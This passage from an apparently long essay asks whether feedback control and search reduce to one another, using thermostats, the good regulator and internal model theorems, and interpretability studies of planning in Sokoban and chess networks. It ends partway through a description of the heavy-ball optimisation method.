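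If the Neurothermostat controls the same furnace and the heat output in its model is corrected, it predicts 16.2 degrees with the furnace on and 17.5 with it off. Every sequence of actions that uses the furnace burns more gas and causes more discomfort, so it leaves the furnace off. The room still cools to 12.8 degrees, but no available action would have kept it warmer.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a definition by calling a system an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow perfectly, but would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. The paper also uses the reversed heater as an example. An existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the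 heater. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by this definition, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning, according to the paper, because they stay fixed after training, although the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world.

Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way, an adaptive mouse starts to choose left. The method can also identify the mouse's goal. If the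 experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues state that the mouse has to know about the change, for example from repeated trials. This condition matters for the heater because the Neurothermostat, as Mozer and colleagues describe it, learns the occupants' habits but uses constants for the house and furnace. Unless someone corrects them after the prank, it predicts 18.8 degrees, measures 16.2, and plans again from 16.2 with the same wrong furnace constant. It compares 4,096 sequences before each decision but wrongly turns the furnace on every time, and the temperature falls to −1 degrees, as it does with the ordinary thermostat. An investigator who can't see inside the device can't tell a planner with outdated constants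 from a device that never planned, and so couldn't exclude this case as an unfair test.

The opposite error is possible too. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that a controller can stabilise a plant without knowing whether its pushes move the plant forwards or backwards. A simple controller based on his idea works on the plant x' = x + bu, where b is either 1 or −1 and the controller doesn't know which. It stores one extra number θ, which starts at zero and grows at the rate x², and its action is

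u = θ² cos θ · x.

The multiplier θ² cos θ is called a Nussbaum gain. As θ grows, the gain swings between positive and negative values, and the swings get wider. To see why this works, note that ½x² changes at the rate x² + b(θ² cos θ)x², and that x² is the rate at which θ grows. Adding up over time gives

½x² = ½x₀² + θ + b(θ² sin θ + 2θ cos θ − 2 sin θ),

where x₀ is the starting deviation. If θ grew forever, the term bθ² sin θ would eventually make the right-hand side negative, whichever sign b has. The left-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so θ must stop growing, and that happens only if x dies out. Starting from a deviation of 1, the deviation rises to about 2.3 before it dies out if b is 1, and to about 7.1 if b is −1. The gain settles near −7 in one case and near 37 in the other.

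This controller passes a reversal test without predicting the result of any action. It keeps changing the gain for as long as the deviation persists, but it doesn't score the gains it has tried and can't return to the best one. Someone might still call this a search through possible gains, carried out on the plant itself. Whether the controller meets the definition of Kenton and colleagues depends on what counts as its policy. The current gain adapts to the sign of b, but the complete rule, including the equation for θ, never changes. The test detects adaptation, which a controller can achieve with or without ranking predicted results.

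### Looking for a world-model

A device that compares the results of actions before taking them needs some way to predict those results, so finding a world-model inside a controller might seem to be good evidence that it ranks actions. Several theorems appear to show that all good controllers contain a world-model, but they use the word "model" in different senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply "world model" to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

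The best-known result is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A system is in a random state S, a regulator produces a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, as low as possible. A thermostat that always brings the room to 350°F is optimal by this standard, because the outcome never varies. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, so the same state always gets the same response.

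*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) illustrates the proof with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One outcome then occurs 5/6 of the time and the other 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator therefore never randomises between responses with different outcomes. Randomising between responses with the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity.

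The good regulator theorem proves much less than its paper's title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that copies its input to its output would qualify as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the exact state of the system. In the replies to Harwood's exposition, Richard Kennaway objected that the theorem doesn't cover a room thermostat, because a thermostat measures the outcome, not the disturbance that causes it. Harwood suggested dividing time into steps, so that each action depends on the previous outcome. Kennaway replied that time is continuous and that this only hides the feedback loop.

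Conant and Ashby claimed that the theorem also covers controllers that respond to errors, but they considered such control inferior because an error has to occur before the controller can correct it. Their example of better control is a cow in a stream of icy air, whose brain temperature rises without first falling because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the brain. I think Kennaway is right about the proof, because it allows the thermostat's response to depend on the current disturbance, whereas dividing time into steps gives the thermostat information about the last outcome.

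Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding conditions that force the controller to store something. Suppose a heating controller gets a weather forecast at night and in the morning learns which rooms to heat and how warm they should be. It has to make the best possible decision for every instruction, while storing as little as possible overnight. Suppose also that for any two different probability distributions over the weather, some instruction would call for different actions. Wentworth proves that the controller must then store something equivalent to the probability distribution over the weather given the forecast. That is a model in a much more ordinary sense. But the controller could still use a table to turn the stored distribution and the morning's instruction into an action, without comparing anything.

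Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a different result in 1976, the internal model principle. They assumed a linear plant and disturbances generated by known linear equations. They required the controller to bring the error to zero despite these disturbances, even if the plant's coefficients change slightly. They proved that any such controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the equations that generate the disturbances.

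The simplest example is an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. Take the plant x' = x + u + d, where d is a steady push of unknown size. The law u = −3x leaves the plant resting at d/2. Now add a stored number z that changes at the rate x, and use

u = −3x − z.

The plant can rest only when x is zero, since otherwise z keeps changing. At rest, the action must cancel the push, so z equals d. If the push is 4, the old law leaves a deviation of 2, while the new one leaves no deviation and z settles at 4. A steady push obeys d' = 0, and z obeys the same equation whenever x is zero, so the integrator is the required copy. If the push varied as a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

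*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this notion of a model with interpreting a physical system as having beliefs. An interpretation map assigns to each internal state of a system a probability distribution over states of the outside world. One could, for example, read z = 4 as the belief that the push is 4. Even on this generous reading, the controller has beliefs only about the push. To choose an action, it multiplies x by −3 and subtracts z, and no part of it represents what would happen under a different action. A controller can therefore contain a model without comparing actions. Russell and Norvig's classification of agents, which *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises, calls such devices model-based reflex agents. They have an internal model but still act on fixed condition-action rules.

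Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer to the kind of model a planner needs. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Its transition probabilities stay fixed, at least two actions are available, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent accepts many different goals, including sequences of up to n subgoals, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They prove that an investigator who has only the agent's policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

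√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Their method offers the agent a choice between incompatible goals. In a simplified version, the goals might be that a sticky door opens on at most six of the next ten pushes, or that it opens on more than six. The agent's first move reveals which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the likelier one. The investigator changes the number six until the choice switches, then uses the switching point to estimate how often the door opens. For a transition with probability 0.5, an optimal agent that handles sequences of 51 subgoals reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent that achieves goals only half as often as an optimal one has to handle 101 subgoals to guarantee the same accuracy.

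Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't work on an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, because such an agent's policy doesn't determine any useful bound on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main claim to partially observed environments.

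The result doesn't apply to a household thermostat, which can't pursue long sequences of varied goals. For controllers that can, the result concerns the information in their policies. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world-model, because their algorithm can recover one from the other. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history could satisfy the theorem, but as with the printed table of routes, looking up an entry would involve no prediction.

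Philosophers have had a similar dispute about James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. In 1995 Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computer that measures the speed, subtracts the target, calculates a correction and moves the valve. He argued that the real governor doesn't represent anything, because the arms and the engine influence each other continuously and "representation" is too simple a word for this relationship.

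William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the linkage uses that information. In an idealised governor, arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees from the vertical at one turn per second, and at about 66 degrees at 1.1 turns per second. When the speed changes suddenly, the arms lag briefly, which supports van Gelder's view that the relationship is complicated. I still find Bechtel's account more convincing, because a representation can be out of date. But the angle represents only the present speed. To rank actions, the governor would also have to represent at least two valve positions and evaluate what each would do.

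### Comparing statistical hypotheses

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask a question that an investigator can answer from behaviour alone. Is it better to explain a system's actions by a rule from inputs to outputs, or by a goal that it pursues? They call a system described in the first way a device and one described in the second way an agent. They give the two classes of explanation equal prior probability and use Bayes' theorem:

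P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was initially, and M_d is the same average for the device hypotheses. An agent hypothesis combines a goal with the assumption that the system usually takes a best action for that goal and occasionally makes a mistake.

They apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses let each move depend only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. Suppose the triangle is facing the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it, and walks straight to the red one in ten steps. Their formulas give this walk a probability of about 1/44 under the agent hypotheses, because there are four possible goals and the rate of mistakes is unknown. Under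 the device hypotheses the probability is about 1/286, because the rule for facing an empty square could have produced any of four moves. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If the triangle instead followed the walls and kept passing balloons, the device hypotheses would be favoured, because a short list of reactions would predict its path and no single goal would.

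This comparison is evidence for an informative redescription but not about mechanism, because a hypothesis scores well if it predicts the next action, however the system chose it. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without the program's tree search. A list of the network's weights would be long and apparently arbitrary, while the goal of winning at Go is short and predicts a lot. By their account, there can still be strong reason to describe a purely reactive system like this as an agent. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

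The answer also depends on which hypotheses the investigator allows and how she weights them. Orseau and colleagues warn that if device hypotheses are penalised for computing time but agent hypotheses are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to give a shorter description of it. They add that because the method considers only what a system actually does, it can mistake accidental success for agency, as with the rock in the pipe. More data of the same kind won't correct that mistake, but an experiment that widens the pipe might.

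### What the ranking leaves out

Describing a controller by a ranking doesn't show when the options were evaluated or who evaluated them. The Neurothermostat compares sequences every ten minutes. The designers of an ordinary thermostat may have compared switching rules long ago, and the occupants may compare temperatures when they choose a setting. Kalman's theorem identifies a cost function that the law u = −3x minimises, but an engineer might have found the gain by turning a knob until the machine stopped shaking. The difference matters in practice if, for example, the price of gas doubles. Changing one number makes the Neurothermostat use the new price in every later decision, while an ordinary thermostat runs as before until someone thinks about the bill and lowers the setting.

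The ranking also doesn't show how much computation a controller needs. At 144 decisions a day, the Neurothermostat evaluates almost 590,000 sequences, and planning four hours ahead instead of two would raise the number per decision from 4,096 to nearly 17 million. Predicting who will be at home could add as much work again, so Mozer and colleagues considered only patterns in which the house changes between occupied and empty at most twice. Counting from the current state, this leaves 79 patterns instead of 4,096, and they found that the decisions were the same. The ordinary thermostat needs no computer, but a score of 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest describes both devices equally well.

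A ranking of actions and a ranking of results can predict different behavior under new conditions. At 18 degrees, "on before off" and "warmer before colder" both fit the behavior of a thermostat, a planner that updates its model and a planner that doesn't. After the prankster reverses the furnace, the thermostat still turns the furnace on, which fits the ranking of actions, whereas the planner that updates its model follows the ranking of results and leaves the furnace off. The other planner also ranks warmer before colder, but its old model wrongly predicts that the furnace will warm the room, so it turns the furnace on and the room freezes.

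## Looking for search inside trained networks

Engineers built the Neurothermostat's planner, but training can also produce a controller whose internal steps nobody chose. In 2019, a researcher who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisation pointed to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five in a reply to Demski. These systems play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and they do well in complex environments although their designers built no explicit search into them. Both are recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. The researcher thought it unlikely but not implausible that they use this recurrence to search. A simple task needs only a simple rule, but a rocket that has to pick its own target and evade countermeasures seemed to require more than a formula.

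Networks like these offer the best available test of whether a reactive policy compares actions internally, because nobody gave them a search procedure and researchers can read and alter every number inside them.

### What would count as finding search

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, start from the definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally, and conclude that they don't know what internal search would look like. People often search without listing and scoring complete candidates. Someone planning a long journey knows that almost any plan involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, and can settle both before comparing complete itineraries. A chess player may look for threats first, because every good plan has to deal with them. A network that worked this way might never represent a complete candidate, in which case an investigator who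 looked only for one would miss the search.

In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson (2024) tried to define search in a way that covers all these cases. Roughly, search generates initial sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and stops when it chooses a single action. Hudson calls this definition useless because it is too broad to tell anyone what to look for in a network. Hudson proposes looking instead for smaller steps, such as generating options, eliminating them, scoring them, comparing them without scores, or modifying them. These are easier to define, though some are interchangeable. For example, merging two options is the same as modifying one and eliminating the other. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats search as a matter of degree, with a process being more search-like the more candidates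 it evaluates before it returns the best.

One reader of Hudson's essay objected that language models already search, because they score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choose one that seems probable. Hudson replied that producing probabilities doesn't require search. The same issue arises for game-playing networks whose last layer scores each available move. This is selection under a literal reading of the definition used here, because it involves a list, an evaluation and a choice.

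Suppose someone trains a network to copy a thermostat that switches with a metal strip. At every reading, the network scores "on" and "off" and picks the option with the higher score. Unlike the metal strip, the network ranks the options, but its scores only encode the old switching rule, and nothing in it predicts the temperature. So the scores in the last layer are very weak evidence of search, and we have to look at how the network computes them.

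An investigator can ask four questions about a trained network: whether it represents actions it will take later, whether it also represents alternative actions and compares them, whether altering these representations changes what it does, and whether it does better with more computing time. The answer can be yes to some of these and no to others, and only the second question is directly about comparison.

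The usual tool for finding a representation is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact from the numbers inside a network. NicholasKees and janus warn that a probe may instead detect something correlated with that fact. Researchers have trained probes to read "king safety" from a chess network, for example, but such a probe might be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Intervening on the network helps, although it is hard to change one feature without disturbing others. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

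### Direct and amortised optimisation

Some writers on AI distinguish two ways of producing good answers. Let f(x, a) be the value of action a in situation x. A direct optimiser works out

a* = arg max f(x, a)

when situation x arises. An amortised optimiser relies on past answers. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function g until g(x; θ) comes close to good answers for many past situations. From then on the device only evaluates g. The word comes from accounting: the device pays the cost of optimising in advance and spreads it over all later uses. The network that imitates a heating planner's decisions is an amortised optimiser.

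A direct optimiser can search deeper when given more computing time, whereas an amortised one evaluates its function and stops. The amortised optimiser takes little computation to run, but it needs many training examples and depends on how well its function generalises to new situations. Many systems combine the two. In chess engines modelled on AlphaZero, a network suggests moves, a tree search explores them, and training moves the network's suggestions closer to the search's results.

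An amortised optimiser might still contain a search. The label "amortised" describes where g came from and how one uses it, not how the network computes it. A large enough network might compute g by running a few steps of direct optimisation.

NicholasKees and janus give a reason to expect this. A program that looks ahead through possible moves can be much shorter than the book of openings it replaces, so a training process that favours compact solutions might find the program. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that this argument is much weaker in modern deep learning, where programs have a fixed amount of computation and there is no strong pressure for short descriptions. NicholasKees and janus also point to an obstacle in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and no layer can pass information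 back to itself. If a search needs its evaluation routine at five successive stages, training has to build that routine five times. A recurrent network reuses the same layers, so it needs to learn the routine only once.

The task matters as well. *Searching for Search (old)*, an abandoned draft of the 2022 essay, contrasts a hill with a single peak, which you can climb by always stepping uphill, with a cryptographic puzzle, which you can solve only by trying possibilities one after another because no guess helps you choose the next. A maze lies in between, because it has plenty of structure but you often can't tell whether an early turn leads to the exit. Researchers have found most of their evidence in games of this intermediate kind.

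### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network for such games. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without giving the network a model of the game. In the version that later researchers examined, three layers run three times before each move, and their state carries over to the next move.

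This network rivalled MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and searches through it. Its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first picture of the board ten times before moving. Guez and colleagues took such behaviour as a sign of planning. The improvement is suggestive, but extra time also helps devices that don't compare options. For example, the integrator that cancels a steady push gets closer to the right correction the longer it runs.

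In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network they had trained on 250 million moves. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They began with two probes that made predictions for each square of the 8 × 8 board. One predicted whether the player would step onto the square again and from which direction, and the other predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Each probe had five possible answers, one for each direction and one for "never". It used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, so it had 160 parameters and could hardly work out a plan by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the network's internal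 state, so the network represents its future actions and their effects on the boxes.

The evidence that the network compares alternatives was weaker. When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form several paths at once, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an appealing route appears first, then gives way to a longer one because the first can't work. In others, two boxes exchange targets. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. It consists of examples, and a network could replace one route with another without comparing them.

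The interventions gave clearer results. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and the unmodified network took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the network then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar size. Steering a box onto a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. So the network acts on the plan that the probes detect.

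They also made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of what the player would later do became more accurate during the wait. This is better evidence than a higher solve rate because it shows that the plan itself improved. In snapshots from the first 50 million moves of training, the benefit from waiting grew along with the probes' accuracy.

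Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined how a DRC network builds its plan. Each layer of their network stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, and many of these channels correspond to a direction of movement. A high number at a square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

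The network builds paths starting at the boxes and the targets. Learned weights extend each path one square at a time, more strongly straight ahead than around a corner. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers. The same weights carry these negative numbers back along a blocked path, which erases its last steps and lets another path grow. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

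In a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down and then right, the other right and then down, both "down" and "right" start out active on the box's square, and each weakens the other. A toy calculation shows how a small lead can settle the choice. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and in each round each strength is multiplied by 1.5 and then reduced by the other's strength from the previous round. After one round they are 0.30 and 0.20, and after two they are 0.25 and 0. In the real network, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within the first few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network represents competing actions and has a specific mechanism for choosing between them.

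They also tested whether the network relies on these channels. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan, and stopped them from keeping information from one step to the next. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. To control for group size, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the plan channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3%. Changing the movement channels directly made the player take a different action in 88% of cases. Probes succeeded less often, especially for the player's own movements, because they put some weight on channels that are only correlated with the plan. NicholasKees and janus had warned of the same problem.

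Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. The claim about planning is well supported. The network generates several routes, prunes those that fail and keeps one, which fits the definition of search used here better than anything a thermostat does. The claim about a value function is more doubtful. Every step in the game slightly reduces the reward, so a value function should give longer routes lower values, but the strengths in the channels don't reflect length. The network doesn't measure how long routes are, as a route planner does when it compares 29 minutes with 34. It usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make it take the longer of two routes.

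Whether a race counts as an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads "objective function that is explicitly represented". Targets add positive numbers and obstacles add negative ones, so the network represents part of what makes a route good. But the preference for short routes exists only in the timing, so an investigator looking for a stored goal would miss it.

### Chess

The chess network is a harder case because it is a transformer and so can't run its layers repeatedly. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it turns a position into a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without tree search, it still reaches a rating above 2600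 on the chess website Lichess. It was trained to imitate the results of an earlier model's tree search, so in origin it is an amortised optimiser.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where rules of thumb would fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is good only because it allows the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should store something about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

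To test this, they used activation patching. They changed a small detail of the position, such as one piece, in a way that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing its internal numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a 50% chance to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

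Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. They set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move in 92% of puzzles, against 15% when trained on a network with random weights.

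Leela thus represents a future action, and interfering with that representation changes its choice. Jenner and colleagues followed only the correct line of play in each puzzle, and state that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. The network could look ahead along a single line the way a person checks a hunch, without comparing it with others. A reader of Hudson's essay suggested a more direct test of comparison, which is to use probes to look for bad continuations and see whether they are easier to find in early layers than in late ones. If the network generates options and discards the poor ones, traces of the discarded options should fade in later layers.

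Another gap is that the landing square of the second move, the opponent's reply, mattered less than expected, even though a full look-ahead has to take the reply into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles, many of which begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures. Their results were also weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. They deliberately selected for positions that require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in an ordinary game.

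The question about extra time doesn't apply directly to the network, which makes one pass through its layers and so can't spend longer on a difficult position. The complete engine can, but only because its designers added a tree search outside the network.

Later work has used the same version of Leela, which Jenner and colleagues had adjusted to see only the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that this makes altered positions easier to construct without making the network play worse. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead itself fails there or works normally and is overridden. Its subtitle, *Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gives the second explanation. If so, a network can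 contain the machinery for looking ahead and still move by habit, so finding the machinery in one set of positions doesn't show that it determines the move in another.

We can't answer any of these questions from strong play alone. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network in 2024 that uses no external search. Jenner and colleagues describe it as similar to Leela's in design and strength, and suggest that it too may have learned to look ahead or search internally. Their guess is reasonable, but a network could also reach the same strength in another way, and we couldn't tell from its results against opponents which method it used.

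### From these networks to other controllers

The Sokoban results are strong evidence that a policy without a built-in search can be more than a collection of reflexes. They are not evidence that every policy compares actions, and the thermostat is a counterexample to that claim. Even among networks, the evidence is narrow. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks, but all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a network of another type, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

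If the claim that control reduces to search is about mechanism, it has to be tested one system at a time. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the lack of a planner in the design shows whether a system searches. Testing the claim on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five would require looking for competing actions in their recurrent state and, if there are any, showing that disabling the comparison between them changes the choice.

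## Rewriting a search as a feedback loop

The opposite claim, that search reduces to feedback control, also has to be tested on particular systems. A short program for finding the square root of 2 has the three things a mechanistic reduction requires: a measurement, a correction that depends on it, and an effect of that correction on the next measurement.

### A program that recovers from interference

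Alex Flint presents the program in *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay that asks what a computer solving an optimisation problem has in common with a team of people building a house. The program minimises the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at the square root of 2 and at its negative, and positive everywhere else. It starts from an estimate of 1, computes the slope of the function there, and moves the estimate a little way downhill:

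new x = x − α · 4x(x² − 2).

The expression after α is the slope, or gradient, and α is the step size, here 0.001. This method is called gradient descent. At x = 1 the gradient is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats the step until the gradient is within a hundred-millionth of zero, which takes about 1,300 steps.

In control terms, the estimate is the state, and the gradient is the error signal, which the loop drives to zero. The update adds a small multiple of the error to a running total, so it is an integral controller, like the integrator that cancels a constant disturbance to the system being controlled.

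The engineer would then ask what happens to a small error e, the difference between the estimate and √2. The function's curvature is 12x² − 8, which equals 16 at the solution. The gradient near the solution is therefore about 16e, and each step of size α multiplies the error by about 1 − 16α. The error shrinks to zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the step size must be below 0.125. With a step size of 0.001, the factor is 0.984 and the error halves about every 43 steps. With a step size of 0.1, the factor is −0.6, so the estimate jumps to the other side of the root at each step but converges much faster. With a step size of 0.13, the estimate never settles and ends up alternating between about 1.26 and 1.53, much as a room with a thermostat warms and cools around its setting.

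Flint considered what happens if someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate while the program is running. Suppose the estimate has reached 1.414 and someone changes it to 3. The gradient at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and within 400 steps the estimate is back within a thousandth of √2. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if someone changed a variable in the middle of a loop. This one returns the same answer, except for the last few digits, which depend on when it stops.

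The essay's claim that the first estimate can be any number is too strong. From −1, the estimate settles at −√2. From 0, the program stops at once and returns 0, because the gradient there is zero. From 20, the first step overshoots to −11.8, and the estimate then settles at −√2. If the starting point is further from zero than about 22.4, the estimate diverges. For example, from 23 it goes to −25.5, then 40.5, then −225. So the basin of attraction of √2, the set of starting states that lead to it, is limited, and its edges depend on the step size.

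Within those limits, this is a mechanistic reduction. The program measures a gradient, corrects the estimate by an amount that depends on it, and measures the gradient again at the new estimate. Reversing the sign of the correction makes the estimate drift from 1 to 0, where the function has a local peak, which confirms that the feedback loop drives the search.

But the program is an odd example of a search because it never compares two candidates. It calculates the score (x² − 2)² for each estimate but never uses the result. It still fits the definition of search used here, since it generates candidates, evaluates each one by its slope and returns the last. The reduction is easy partly because the program was already so close to a controller. Simulated annealing, which compares the scores of two candidates before deciding which to keep, is a less convenient example for the argument.

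### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint generalises from the program to define an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it on the way. For the program, the target is a computer memory that holds √2. For a ball in a valley, the target is the bottom and the basin is the whole valley. If someone pushes the ball halfway up the side, it rolls back down. The house under construction also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

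The definition excludes several things that might look similar. If you move one ball on a billiard table while the others are still bouncing, the balls come to rest in different places than they otherwise would. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to exclude, keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring back a molecule that has escaped, so its target set is no smaller than its basin. Flint excludes the bottle cap without asking whether anything inside the system searches.

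He also proposes ways optimizing systems can differ. One is how many kinds of interference they can withstand. Another, which he calls duality, is whether one part does the optimizing and another part undergoes it. A robot moving a vase has this division, but a growing tree doesn't. A third is retargetability, which is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing one number in the square-root program from 2 to 3 makes it compute √3, while no comparably tiny change makes the ball roll into another valley. Retargetability doesn't separate search from control, though, because turning a thermostat's dial retargets it too.

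A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the definition restates what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer also found the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin is the same as a system starting there. This seems right for the cases in the essay, and it makes the definition less useful for the reduction. A ball can have an attractor without a sensor or control law, so a search that has an attractor doesn't necessarily share a mechanism with the thermostat. Another reader mentioned a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. It recovers from any overwriting, but it sets the variable to 0 whatever its value, so it isn't correcting an error. The evidence that the square-root program is a feedback loop comes from its update rule, because recovery alone wouldn't establish that.

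Whether a search counts as an optimizing system also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In the discussion of Demski's essay on selection and control, one reader proposed that everything that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another objected that a search takes place inside a world-model, which may be wrong. For example, a route planner's map might still show a bridge that the city has demolished. The planner alone may qualify, because its memory reliably ends up containing the quickest route on the map. But the planner and the traveller together don't, because the traveller ends up at the river instead of the destination.

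### The general form of a gradient method

In 2016, Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard wrote a whole family of optimisation methods as feedback loops of one form:

ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cξₖ, uₖ = ∇f(yₖ).

Here ξ stands for the numbers the method stores, y is the point where it measures the gradient, and u is the gradient there. The first two equations describe a linear system, and the third feeds the gradient back into it. For gradient descent on a single variable, A and C are 1, and B is −α.

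The heavy-ball method needs two stored numbers, the current estimate and the previous one. It adds a fraction β of the last move to the next one, so the estimate keeps some momentum:

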